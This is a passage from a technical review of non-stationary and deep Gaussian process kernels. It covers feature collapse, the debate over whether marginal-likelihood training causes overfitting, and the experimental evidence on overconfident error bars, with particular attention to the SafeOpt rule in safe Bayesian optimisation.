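James and Guinness tested models with varying variance and varying noise on twelve public datasets of 2,570 to 53,437 observations. For most datasets, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units or a linear function was enough. They compared these models with a stationary model and a hierarchical one, which places a Gaussian process prior on the varying parameters and approximates the posterior. Their models had the lowest squared error on nine datasets and the best log score on eight. On 55,296 values from a climate model, the network identified the regions of high variance and took 887 seconds, compared with 4,305 for the hierarchical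 model.

These datasets are hundreds of times larger than those of a safe search, and James and Guinness write that the method may not suit small ones. They also name two limits that matter for safety: predictions far from the training data may be poor, as with any neural network, and the network returns a single value for each parameter with no measure of uncertainty. The error bars are therefore computed as if the estimated variance were known. The hierarchical model represents this uncertainty but requires more computation. The experiments also kept the lengthscale constant, so they do not show whether a network can learn where correlations should end.

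SEEK, the kernel of Negarandeh and colleagues, uses networks to mix several base kernels $c_m$:

$$k(x,x')=\phi\!\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m(x)^\top w_m(x')\,c_m(x,x')+b(x)^\top b(x')\right).$$

The networks compute the weight vectors $w_m$ and the offset vector $b$ from the input. The outer function $\phi$ must have a power series with no negative coefficients, as the exponential does, to guarantee a valid kernel. SEEK performed best overall in the comparison described above. On three engineering datasets, its score for the quality of 95 per cent intervals was two to three times better than a stationary kernel's. These included a robot-arm problem on which the stationary kernel's predictions were slightly more accurate.

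SEEK's advantage over the stationary kernel depended on the amount of data. On Mount St Helens, SEEK did better at every sample size except the smallest, 100 points, which were too few for either model to capture the terrain. Negarandeh and colleagues describe a dilemma in which flexible kernels are most useful when data are scarce, which is also when they are most likely to overfit.

### Parameters for inputs that nobody has tested

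All these kernels have parameters tied to particular locations, and the readings don't directly constrain those parameters at locations without readings. The marginal likelihood uses kernel values only between tested inputs, so with tests at or below 0.20, the lengthscale at 0.26 does not appear in it. In the Gibbs example, the rule admits 0.26 if the lengthscale there is between about 0.13 and 0.37 and excludes it otherwise, but lengthscales inside and outside this range fit the reading at 0.20 equally well. The readings also don't directly constrain a treed model's split beyond the last test or the Attentive Kernel's membership vector at an untested input.

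In practice, the model still needs a lengthscale where there are no readings. A network provides one by extending the pattern it learned from tested inputs. In a safe search those inputs lie in the flat region, so the network is likely to carry a long lengthscale across the boundary. A prior that favors short lengthscales or frequent splits would make predictions more cautious, but that caution would not be learned from the readings and would apply wherever there are none.

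More data from the safe region may not determine the lengthscales. Negarandeh and colleagues point out that many different lengthscale functions can have similar likelihoods, so the parameters may be uncertain even among the tested inputs. Chen and colleagues found that fitting to sparse, unrepresentative data can produce wrong lengthscales, which then send the robot to the wrong places. They avoided this with the survey path across the whole area, but a safe search cannot follow such a path, since part of it would cross the unsafe region. As an alternative, they suggest holding the parameters fixed at first, which requires some prior knowledge of the terrain.

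The Wide Area Augmentation System, which corrects GPS positions for aircraft approaching runways in the United States, faces a similar problem. It uses a stationary Gaussian process to estimate how much the ionosphere delays GPS signals. As Ovadia describes, the system widens the error bars by a factor that grows with how badly the readings fit the model. The factor is smaller when the readings are smooth, even if there is a disturbance that no receiver has yet observed. The system therefore has a separate "ionospheric threat model" to protect users against variation that is extremely hard to predict from limited observations.

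## How neural-network features can make the variance too small

Deep kernel learning replaces the warping curve with a neural network. The network $g$ turns each input into a short list of numbers, called features, and an ordinary stationary kernel $k$ measures distances between them:

$$k_g(x,x')=k\big(g(x),g(x')\big).$$

Deep kernel learning uses the input-warping formula with a neural network as the map, so the kernel is valid for the same reason. A Beta curve has two parameters for each input and keeps the inputs in order, whereas a network can have thousands of weights. The network can stretch one region without squeezing another, but it can also fold the input space or map distant inputs to the same features.

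### Training the network with the Gaussian process

The marginal likelihood trains the network's weights together with the lengthscale, the signal variance and the noise. If $K$ is the kernel matrix of the tested inputs with the noise variance added to its diagonal, the derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to $K$ is

$$\tfrac12\left(K^{-1}yy^\top K^{-1}-K^{-1}\right).$$

The chain rule turns this into a derivative with respect to each feature, and backpropagation then gives the derivative with respect to each weight. Training therefore moves the tested inputs in feature space to make the observed readings more probable.

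*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) traces the idea to Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2007 trained a network on inputs alone and then fine-tuned it with the marginal likelihood. In *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2014, conference version 2016), Calandra, Peters and colleagues dropped the first stage and trained the network and the Gaussian process together. They wanted to model functions with abrupt changes, such as those caused by a walking robot's feet striking the ground.

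One test used a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$. The models were trained on 100 slightly noisy readings and predicted the value at 500 inputs between $-5$ and 5. A Gaussian process using two features from a network with six hidden units had a root mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.58 for one using a squared-exponential kernel on the original input. The network had put the two sides of the jump in different parts of feature space, so the Gaussian process only had to fit a smooth function.

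*Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015; conference version 2016) gave the method its name. Approximating the kernel matrix with a regular grid of points in feature space made training practical for datasets of up to two million readings. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016) extended the method to classification and to training on small batches of data.

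In the 2015 paper, Wilson and colleagues also claimed that the model's "complexity is automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood", without the need for regularisation or cross-validation. This claim was later disputed. It relies on the marginal likelihood's complexity penalty, which works reasonably well for a kernel with a handful of parameters, but their networks had far more. For datasets with fewer than 6,000 readings, the layers had 1,000, 500, 50 and 2 units. On a dataset with 19 inputs and 3,338 readings, this gave about 546,000 weights and biases, or more than 160 per reading. They also first trained each network by itself to minimise squared error, so they didn't rely on the marginal likelihood alone.

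Calandra and colleagues were more cautious, warning that the model tends to overfit when the network has more parameters than there are readings. In their step-function experiments, the model sometimes put the jump slightly to one side of its true position where nearby readings were sparse. *Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) repeats the warning about sparse data around discontinuities.

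### The boundary example with a network

In the running example, the safety function drops from 1 to $-1$ at $x=0.25$. After one reading of 1 at $x=0.20$, a stationary kernel with a lengthscale of 0.2 gave the unsafe input 0.26 a lower bound of 0.37. Suppose now that a network places these two inputs only 0.01 apart in feature space, and the lengthscale there is also 0.2. The correlation becomes

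$$e^{-0.01^2/(2\cdot0.2^2)}=0.99875,$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-0.99875^2}=0.05$. With $\beta=2$ the lower bound is

$$0.999-2\times0.05=0.90.$$

The SafeOpt rule admits the unsafe input. Under the model, the probability that its value lies below the threshold is less than $10^{-88}$. The true value is 40 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 6.7 for the stationary kernel. Increasing $\beta$ hardly helps, because the rule would exclude the input only if $\beta$ were about 20 or more.

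If two inputs are a small feature distance $d$ apart, a noise-free test at one leaves a standard deviation of roughly $\sigma_f d/\ell$ at the other, where $\sigma_f^2$ is the signal variance. Halving the distance roughly halves the standard deviation, which can get arbitrarily close to zero.

A different network could place 0.20 and 0.26 one unit apart. The correlation would then be about 0.000004 and the lower bound about $-2$, so the rule would exclude the unsafe input. The reading at 0.20 can't be used to choose between the two networks, because with a single test the marginal likelihood depends on the kernel only through the prior variance at the tested input, which is the same wherever a network places that input.

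### Feature collapse

A neural network can map clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. The Gaussian process widens its error bars with distance from the data in feature space, so an unfamiliar input with the same features as a tested one gets equally narrow error bars.

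Even a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common kind of neural-network unit, can reduce the variance to zero at inputs that have not been measured. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the only feature is $g(x)=\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, every input below 0.5 has the feature value 0. One noise-free reading anywhere in that half of the range then makes the standard deviation exactly zero throughout it, including at inputs beyond the drop.

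Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated the problem with two clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network squashed almost the whole plane onto a line. A marked point well away from both clusters ended up on top of the training data.

Learned features are often meant to discard differences between inputs. In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues predicted the angle of a face in a photograph, and their network learned features that varied with the angle and depended little on whose face it was. In that task, photographs of two people at the same angle should have similar features. Discarding a difference becomes dangerous when that difference affects the output.

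The step-function test of Calandra and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from the data whether narrow error bars are justified. They drew the training inputs from a standard normal distribution, so hardly any lay below $-3$ or above 3, but the error bars stayed narrow out to $-5$ and 5. The predictions there were accurate because a step function is level on each side of the step. If the function had dropped again at $x=4$, training readings that stopped short of 4 would have produced the same model with the same narrow error bars.

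### A toy experiment with 200 readings

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested the claim that the marginal likelihood prevents overfitting. They used a standard one-dimensional dataset of 200 noisy readings and a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features. This network has about 5,350 weights and biases, fewer than the 2015 paper recommended for a dataset this small. They applied a squared-exponential kernel to the features and trained all the parameters for 10,000 steps on the full dataset.

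An ordinary Gaussian process fitted the same data with a smooth curve, while the deep kernel produced a jagged one that extrapolated wildly outside the range of the readings. A plain network with the same features was then trained on squared error, with the same learning rate, number of steps and other procedures. It overfitted somewhat, but less than the deep kernel, so adding a Gaussian process made the overfitting worse in this experiment.

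Training was also unstable. In five runs from different random starting weights, the marginal likelihood showed large, sudden spikes, and the runs settled at different final values with very different curves. A lower learning rate helped only slightly.

To see what the network had learned, Ober and colleagues plotted the correlation between the function's value at a chosen input and its value everywhere else. With the ordinary kernel, the correlation was high near the chosen input and fell away on both sides, as expected, but with the deep kernel it was close to 1 across the whole range. Among the fits they compared, one with weaker correlations had a lower marginal likelihood. When they repeated the experiment on a subset of the readings, the overfitting was substantially worse and the correlations were even higher.

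A Gaussian process can model a jagged curve even with correlations near 1 if the signal variance is large. The prior variance of the difference between two function values is $2\sigma_f^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation and $\sigma_f^2$ is the signal variance. With $\rho=0.99$ and $\sigma_f^2=1$, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.14, which allows only small changes. With $\sigma_f^2=100$, it is 1.4. High correlation therefore produces narrow error bars only if the signal variance does not grow to compensate, and the later dispute was about how the signal variance behaves.

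### Why the data-fit term stops mattering at the optimum

Ober and colleagues explained the overfitting with a short result about the marginal likelihood. Nearly every kernel in use has an adjustable signal variance, so one can write it as $k=\sigma_f^2\hat k$, where $\hat k$ contains only the correlations. Write the noise variance as $\sigma_f^2\hat\lambda$, and let $A=\hat K+\hat\lambda I$, where $\hat K$ is the matrix of correlations between the $n$ tested inputs. Up to a constant, the log marginal likelihood is then

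$$-\frac n2\ln\sigma_f^2-\frac12\ln\det A-\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\,y^\top A^{-1}y.$$

The last term measures data fit and the first two make up the complexity penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives

$$\hat\sigma_f^2=\frac1n\,y^\top A^{-1}y.$$

Substituting this value into the data-fit term leaves only $-n/2$. At the optimum, the data-fit term therefore equals $-n/2$ for every kernel with a free signal variance and a free noise level (their Proposition 1). For 200 readings, this is $-100$, and the term settled near $-100$ in all five runs of the toy experiment.

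Any difference in the final marginal likelihood between two kernels must therefore come from the complexity penalty,

$$\frac n2\ln\hat\sigma_f^2+\frac12\ln\det A.$$

Ober and colleagues argued that training can do little to reduce the signal-variance part of the penalty, because a smaller signal variance would harm the data fit. The main way to reduce the penalty would then be to shrink the determinant, which happens as the inputs become more correlated. A kernel with one lengthscale has few ways to increase the correlation without harming the fit, whereas a network with thousands of weights can adjust each input's position. They concluded that training favours correlation between all the inputs, including those whose values should be independent.

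Van Amersfoort and colleagues extended this argument with an informal proof that a network free to move inputs' features closer together can raise the marginal likelihood without limit, because two tested inputs with identical features and zero noise give the covariance matrix two equal rows and a determinant of zero. The proof assumes the signal variance is already at its optimum and stays there as the features move.

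They add in their abstract that the objective encourages the network to map inputs far from the training data to the same features as training points. But the marginal likelihood includes only tested inputs, so it can't reward this directly. An untested input can get a training point's features only because the network extends a pattern it learned from tested inputs.

### The reply of 2025

Four years later, the original authors of deep kernel learning published a short answer. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept the algebra of Proposition 1 but reject the inference from it. The fitted signal variance isn't a constant that one can set aside, because the formula for $\hat\sigma_f^2$ contains both the readings and the correlations. Substituting it into the whole expression gives, up to a constant,

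$$-\frac n2\ln\!\left(\frac1n\,y^\top A^{-1}y\right)-\frac12\ln\det A.$$

The first term still depends on how well the correlations suit the readings. The data fit now enters the objective through the signal variance and still affects every other parameter, including the network's weights.

They support this by pointing to ordinary Gaussian process fits. In a squared-exponential kernel, a very long lengthscale makes all the inputs highly correlated and the determinant tiny. If training rewarded correlation regardless of the readings, it would always choose such a lengthscale, and the fits would look almost like straight lines, which they usually don't.

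In their reply, Wilson and colleagues do not deny that deep kernels can overfit. They agree that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to predictions on new data, and that results depend on starting values and numerical stability. They dispute that Proposition 1 explains the overfitting, and conclude that it is unclear whether maximising the objective with a flexible kernel would correlate the data too strongly. They also write that deep kernels often succeed without training on small batches, whereas Ober and colleagues attribute much of the method's practical success to such training.

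*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses a training objective that scores predictions for some readings given others. It notes that collapsed features produce overconfident predictions, which the data-fit part of the objective penalises heavily unless they are almost perfect. Other papers have kept the earlier account. *DTI-GP* (2025), which appeared three months after the reply, attributes overfitting in deep kernels to a tendency to correlate the data too strongly. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) treats feature collapse and overconfidence as known faults of unconstrained networks.

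### Testing both arguments on two readings

An example with two noise-free readings shows where each side is right. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two inputs. The network can set $r$ by moving the inputs' features. The determinant of the correlation matrix is $1-r^2$.

If both readings equal 1, the fitted signal variance is $1/(1+r)$. Substituting it into the objective gives, up to a constant that does not depend on $r$,

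$$\ln(1+r)-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

This rises without limit as $r$ approaches 1. If the readings are 1 and $-1$, the fitted signal variance is $1/(1-r)$, and the objective becomes

$$\ln(1-r)-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)=-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

This falls without limit. The table gives the change in the log marginal likelihood relative to uncorrelated inputs, along with the fitted signal variance.

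| Correlation $r$ | Change, readings 1 and 1 | Signal variance | Change, readings 1 and −1 | Signal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | +0.55 | 0.67 | −0.55 | 2 |
| 0.9 | +1.47 | 0.53 | −1.47 | 10 |
| 0.99 | +2.65 | 0.50 | −2.65 | 100 |
| 0.999 | +3.80 | 0.50 | −3.80 | 1,000 |

The data-fit term equals $-1$ in every row, as Proposition 1 requires. The determinant is also the same for both pairs of readings, so the determinant alone would give both the same reward. The rewards differ only because the signal variance differs, which supports the reply. For opposite readings, the signal variance has to grow so much that the resulting penalty is more than twice the gain from the smaller determinant. When the readings agree, the signal variance falls slightly and adds to the reward for correlation, so the surviving data-fit term does not discourage correlation.

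The readings do not have to be exactly equal. For readings $y_1$ and $y_2$ of the same sign, the correlation that maximises the objective is

$$r=\frac{2y_1y_2}{y_1^2+y_2^2}.$$

This gives 0.994 for readings of 1 and 0.9, and 0.8 for readings of 1 and 0.5. The formula measures agreement relative to the prior mean, which is zero here. Subtracting the average from the readings 1 and 0.9 changes them to 0.05 and $-0.05$, and the objective then penalises correlation. Two equal readings would both become zero, and the objective would again reward correlation without limit.

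Measurement noise limits how much two equal readings can raise the log marginal likelihood. If the noise variance is fixed at 1 per cent of the signal variance, the limit is 2.65. But training usually fits the noise level too, and it can then remove the limit by reducing the noise towards zero.

### How a network can choose which inputs agree

A kernel with one lengthscale has to treat all equally spaced neighbouring inputs alike. Suppose four noise-free readings at 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 are 1, 1, $-1$ and $-1$. A squared-exponential kernel gives the matching readings at 0.15 and 0.20 the same correlation as the opposite readings at 0.20 and 0.25. The best lengthscale is about 0.041, and it raises the log marginal likelihood by only 0.48 compared with treating the readings as uncorrelated.

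A network can put the first two inputs close together in feature space, the last two close together, and the two pairs far apart. With a correlation of 0.99 within each pair and none between pairs, the log marginal likelihood rises by $\ln(1.99/0.01)=5.29$. The readings are then about 120 times as probable as under the best single lengthscale. Moving the members of each pair closer together increases this ratio without limit.

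The network can therefore get the reward for correlation that a single lengthscale cannot get with these readings. Grouping the inputs this way describes a step well, and the deep kernel of Calandra and colleagues fitted their step this way, but it is risky for inputs between the groups. Suppose the function drops at 0.25 and the nearest readings on either side are at 0.20 and 0.30. A network could put the drop at 0.28 and still match both readings perfectly. The unsafe inputs from 0.25 to 0.28 would then have the same features as 0.20, and the rule would admit them with almost no error bar. Because training produces a single network, the model cannot represent uncertainty about where the drop is.

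Grouping alone does not explain the toy experiment, where the correlation was near 1 between all inputs although the readings varied. The four readings suggest how this can happen. Suppose the correlation is 0.9999 within each pair and 0.99 between the pairs. The fitted signal variance rises to about 50, and the log marginal likelihood is 2.64 higher than for uncorrelated inputs, well above what the best single lengthscale achieves. The gain would be 9.90 if the correlation between the pairs were zero, so correlating opposite readings does lower the likelihood. But the gain from high correlation within the pairs can outweigh this loss, so a fit can have near-perfect correlation everywhere and still have a high marginal likelihood.

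Proposition 1 doesn't show that training rewards correlation regardless of the readings, and the two-reading calculation contradicts that claim. The reply shows that the readings still limit the correlations, but only weakly when the network is flexible enough to bring together inputs whose readings agree. The jagged fit and the near-unit correlations are observations, so they remain true whatever the explanation is.

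### When all the readings come from the safe side

Neither side of the dispute discusses safe search, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from the calculation, not a measured result. If a safety function is level over its safe range, a safe search collects nearly equal readings, because it tests only inputs in that range. Its data therefore resemble the first pair in the table much more than the second. The marginal likelihood is then higher when the network maps the tested inputs closer together, and there are no readings from beyond the drop to counteract this.

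The reward grows quickly with the number of readings. If $n$ noise-free readings all equal 1 and every pair of inputs has correlation $r$, the log marginal likelihood exceeds that of uncorrelated inputs by

$$\frac{n-1}{2}\,\ln\frac{1+(n-1)r}{1-r}.$$

With $r=0.99$, this gain in log likelihood is 2.65 for two readings and 31 for ten, so the ten readings become about $3\times10^{13}$ times as probable. The fitted signal variance falls to $1/\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$, which is 0.10 for ten readings. In this case, the dependence that the reply emphasises makes the error bars narrower everywhere.

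With a ReLU network, the collapse can extend past the last test. When the input is one-dimensional, the network's features are piecewise linear, so they change at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off. Suppose tests at 0.15 and 0.20 both returned 1, training has given these inputs a correlation of 0.99, and no unit switches between 0.15 and 0.26. The feature distance from 0.20 to 0.26 is then 1.2 times the distance from 0.15 to 0.20. With the fitted signal variance of 0.50, the posterior mean at 0.26 is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.026, so the lower bound is 0.92.

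A unit might switch in that gap and separate the two sides, but nothing in the readings would cause training to put a switch there. Where the units switch depends on the random starting weights and on how training adjusted them to fit the tested inputs. Two networks with different starting weights could therefore fit the same safe readings equally well but give completely different predictions at 0.26.

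Ordinary stationary kernels also become overconfident when all the readings agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) proves that if noise-free readings all differ from the prior mean by the same constant, the maximum-likelihood lengthscale is infinite. The fitted model then predicts the same value at every input, with no uncertainty. This happens with as few as two readings, even when the signal variance or a parametric mean function is fitted at the same time. The paper mentions Bayesian optimisation in a region where the function is constant as a realistic case.

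Karvonen and Oates proved that a stationary kernel's estimated lengthscale is finite whenever noise-free readings are not all offset from the prior mean by the same amount, even if the offsets differ only slightly. They also found that assuming measurement noise makes the fit better behaved, although in numerical tests a high enough assumed noise level made the lengthscale infinite again. A prior on the lengthscale also keeps it finite, but the choice of prior then largely determines the estimate. A deep kernel can become overconfident in more ways, because its network can still move inputs together within any group whose readings agree.

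As with input warping, safe readings can correct the network in time only if the safety function begins to fall before it reaches the threshold. For example, a reading of 0.5 next to one of 1 lowers the best-fitting correlation between them to 0.8, which widens the error bars just beyond the last test.

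## Measured overfitting and overconfidence in deep kernels

The previous section's calculations show how a network can make error bars too small, but only experiments can show how much this happens on real data. The experiments, most of which date from before 2025, concern three faults that are often described together as overfitting: poor average accuracy, poor calibration on familiar inputs (wrongly sized error bars even where training data surround the test point), and too little variance far from the data. A model can have any one of these faults without the others.

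The SafeOpt rule requires a valid lower bound at inputs just outside the tested region, so it depends most on the model's variance away from the data. Calibration near the tested inputs also matters, because the search also tests inputs between them. Average accuracy matters least for a safety decision. A model that predicted a value just below the threshold everywhere, with very wide error bars, would never admit an unsafe input under this rule, though it would be useless for finding good settings.

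### Five regression datasets

After their 2021 toy experiment, Ober and colleagues used five regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They randomly split each dataset 20 times, using 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. They standardised the outputs, so a model that always predicts the average has a root mean squared error of about 1.

The baseline was a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, made sparse by summarising the data with a limited number of representative points. The deep kernel applied the same type of kernel to features from a network. This network had two hidden layers of 50 units for the two small datasets, Boston and Energy, and layers of 1,000, 500 and 50 units for the other three. A plain network of equal depth, trained on squared error, served as a comparison without a Gaussian process.

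Ober and colleagues trained both the network and the deep kernel with full batches, which use every reading at each step, and with minibatches, which use a random subset of 32 or 100 readings. They applied a small penalty on large weights to all the networks.

On the Boston house-price dataset, the full-batch deep kernel reached a log marginal likelihood of 2.47 nats (units of natural logarithm) per reading, compared with −1.66 for the stationary model. The deep kernel therefore made each training reading about 60 times as probable on average, although the stationary figure is only a lower bound. An engineer who chose between the models by marginal likelihood would pick the deep kernel.

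The results on the test data were very different. Each cell below gives the root mean squared error (lower is better), followed by the test log likelihood (higher is better), which is the average log probability density the model assigns to the true values.

| Dataset | Stationary kernel | Network alone, full batch | Deep kernel, full batch | Deep kernel, minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.37 / −0.33 | 0.39 / −132.41 | 0.41 / −67.55 | 0.35 / −1.12 |
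| Energy | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.04 / −0.04 | 0.05 / −2.63 | 0.04 / 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.05 / 1.17 | 0.05 / 1.33 | 0.03 / 1.73 |
| Power | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.21 / −0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| Protein | 0.66 / −1.00 | 0.58 / −1.09 | 0.59 / −1.86 | 0.57 / −1.29 |

The full-batch deep kernel had a lower error than the stationary kernel on every dataset except Boston, but a worse log likelihood on every dataset except Kin40K. On Energy, its error was a quarter of the stationary kernel's, but its log likelihood was 2.78 lower. Inaccurate predictions were therefore not the main cause of the worse log likelihoods, even on Boston, where the two errors were close.

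Judging by the log likelihoods, the full-batch deep kernel did worse than the plain full-batch network on Energy, Power and Protein, as in the toy experiment, but better on Boston and Kin40K.

### How to read a log likelihood

A short calculation separates the size of the errors from the size of the error bars. If a model gives every prediction the same standard deviation $s$, and its root mean squared error is $e$, its average log likelihood is

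$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\ln s-\frac{e^2}{2s^2}.$$

The score is highest when the model's standard deviation $s$ equals its typical error $e$. The deep kernel's error on Boston was 0.41, which would give a score of −0.53 with $s=e$. Its actual score of −67.55 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.035, so its typical error was about 12 times its standard deviation. On Energy the ratio was about 3.5. The stationary kernel scored −0.33 on Boston, slightly better than the −0.42 that a single well-chosen standard deviation would give, so its error bars were about the right size.

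These ratios assume equal widths, and we can't tell from an average whether the errors were spread evenly. If one prediction in twelve missed by 40 standard deviations and the rest were good, the score on Boston would be about as low as if every prediction missed by 12. With $\beta=2$, the lower bound could fail at only a few inputs in the first case and at a large share of them in the second. The log likelihood also penalises predictions that are too low as much as those that are too high, but only true values below the lower bound endanger a machine.

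The random splits also limit the result, because most test readings have similar readings in the training set. The table therefore measures calibration on inputs similar to the training data. It provides little information about the variance outside the range of the data, where a safe search has to make its decisions.

### The effect of small batches

Minibatch training removed most of the overfitting. On Boston, it raised the deep kernel's test log likelihood from −67.55 to −1.12, although the log marginal likelihood fell from 2.47 to 0.47 per reading. The minibatched deep kernel was more accurate than the stationary kernel on all five datasets and had a better test log likelihood on three. Its test log likelihood was still worse on Boston and Protein, so its error bars were not reliable on every dataset.

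Ober and colleagues attribute this improvement, and the practical success of deep kernels in general, to regularisation from the randomness of the batches, not to a higher marginal likelihood.

Kin40K is an exception, because the minibatched model had both the higher training objective and the better test scores. Ober and colleagues suggest that this dataset has little noise and is easy for a deep model. The full-batch model may also not have finished training. They limited its runs to 8,000 steps, whereas the minibatched model took about 57,600 (160 passes through about 36,000 readings in batches of 100).

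These results do not transfer easily to safe search. A search with 30 tests has fewer readings than the experiment's smallest batch, so training with the same batch size would be full-batch training. An engineer could use batches of five, but the experiment does not show whether that would protect a model with so few readings.

### Faces and image classes

Deep kernels should be most useful for images, where distances between raw pixels mean little. Ober and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, using 20,000 of its 23,708 age-labelled face photographs for training. They trained an 18-layer image network on squared error, fitted a Gaussian process to ten features from it, and then trained the two together. They increased the batch size from 100 to 200 to check its effect, and averaged each result over three runs.

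| Measure on UTKFace | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on log marginal likelihood, per reading | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Training log likelihood | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Test root mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Test log likelihood | −4.74 | −10.43 |

The larger batches improved the training objective and the accuracy of the age predictions, but made the test log likelihood much worse. By the equal-width calculation, a typical error grew from about 3.5 to 4.9 standard deviations. An engineer who compared the models only on accuracy would have chosen the one with worse error bars.

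The test log likelihoods have large standard errors, 1.35 for the smaller batches and 2.94 for the larger ones. The effect also appeared, with less noise, when Ober and colleagues enlarged the training set with randomly cropped and mirrored photographs. The deep kernel's test log likelihood fell from −0.76 with the smaller batches to −1.55 with the larger ones. When they froze the network and trained only the Gaussian process, it rose from −0.92 to −0.63. This suggests that further training of the network caused the drop.

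The deep kernel still had much better error bars than the plain network, whose test log likelihood on the original photographs was about −50 at both batch sizes. A network trained on squared error with one fitted noise level gives every face the same uncertainty. The Gaussian process added useful information about uncertainty, but its error bars were still far too narrow.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the deep kernel and the plain network both classified 79 per cent of test images correctly. The deep kernel had a better log likelihood (−1.13 compared with −2.05) and a lower expected calibration error (0.15 compared with 0.18). Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its chosen class and how often that class is right.

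Increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 left the deep kernel's accuracy and calibration error unchanged, but lowered its log likelihood to −1.45. On misclassified images, the typical probability of the correct class fell from about 0.5 to 0.13 per cent. The calibration error therefore did not reflect a change in how confident the model was when it was wrong. These classification scores do not measure error bars on a safety function, so they are only indirect evidence for the SafeOpt rule.

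### Long training on terrain data

The 2023 Attentive Kernel study tested overfitting separately. Chen and colleagues drew 600 random height measurements from each of two terrains, Mount St Helens and the map with flat ground, mountains and ridges. They trained a stationary kernel, a Gibbs kernel, a deep kernel and the Attentive Kernel for 2,000 steps on each terrain. After every step, they scored the model on its training data and on a grid of 10,000 points, using log loss relative to a simple model that predicts the mean and variance of the training data everywhere.

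On the Mount St Helens map, the deep kernel and the Gibbs kernel clearly overfitted, as their training scores kept improving while their test scores got worse. The Attentive Kernel was fairly stable. On the other map, all three non-stationary kernels overfitted.

The deep kernel overfitted even though its network had fewer parameters than there were readings. The network had only three layers of ten units, with about 250 weights and biases for 600 readings. The cause of overfitting is disputed, but feature collapse can't be the only reason why flexible kernels overfit, because the Gibbs kernel also overfitted and has no features that could collapse.

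The main experiments used only one optimisation step per new measurement. With such short training, the deep kernel's average log loss stayed within 0.1 of the stationary kernel's on all four maps when a simulated robot collected measurements along a route it could drive. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the harm, but it also left the deep kernel with little advantage.

On the map with a narrow rough strip, the deep kernel's predictions merged two separate areas of high ground, an error that the average scores do not show. Chen and colleagues saw similar links between non-adjacent places in all the deep kernel's predictions, and attribute them to the network's distortion of the input space. In a safe search, such links would be as dangerous as a warp that folds.

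### Deep kernels in Bayesian optimisation

The main evidence for deep kernels on small datasets comes from optimisation. In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues claim that deep kernels often succeed without small batches, even with few readings. They cite a study that Wilson co-wrote, *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023). It compares a deep kernel with a stationary Matérn kernel and several kinds of Bayesian neural networks, which treat some or all of their weights as uncertain.

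The benchmarks included six standard test functions and six practical problems, such as aligning the mirrors of an optical instrument and tuning the controller of a simulated lunar lander. Most runs began with 5 to 20 evaluations, so the data were nearly as scarce as in safe search. Each method ran ten times on each problem. The deep kernel used the same Matérn kernel as the stationary model but applied it to features from a network with three hidden layers of 128 units each.

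The deep kernel matched the stationary kernel on Branin, a smooth function of two inputs, and on a related problem with two objectives. It did poorly on Ackley, a function with many local optima that Li and colleagues describe as highly non-stationary. This weakens the case for deep kernels, which are supposed to help most with such functions. No model was best on most problems, but the deep kernel ranked among the weaker ones overall.

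The abstract nevertheless describes deep kernel learning as "relatively competitive", mainly because networks whose weights are all uncertain did not consistently beat it despite the extra computation. Deep kernel learning compared less well with the stationary kernel, which Li and colleagues found strong across the benchmarks as a whole but weak when there were many inputs.

Their training procedure also gave the neural models some protection against overfitting. In every round, it trained on 80 per cent of the evaluations with each of nine combinations of prior variance and noise variance, then kept the combination that best predicted the remaining 20 per cent, which were chosen at random. The results therefore show how a deep kernel performs when held-out data guides the choice of these variances, and aren't evidence for the 2015 deep kernel learning paper's claim that the marginal likelihood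 alone prevents overfitting.

The score in these experiments was the best value found, which is a weak test of error bars because an overconfident optimiser can still find a good setting and loses only an evaluation when it tries a bad one. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty more directly by combining the predicted means of one model with the error bars of another. Two kinds of Bayesian neural network often had better means than the stationary Gaussian process but worse error bars. A high reward from such a network could therefore come from its means despite its worse error bars.

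Other evidence favours deep kernels, including the earlier results of Noack and colleagues on X-ray data and of Calandra and colleagues on a step function. Wilson and colleagues also list applications in biological sequence design, materials science, self-driving vehicles and health records, but the reply gives no measurements from them.

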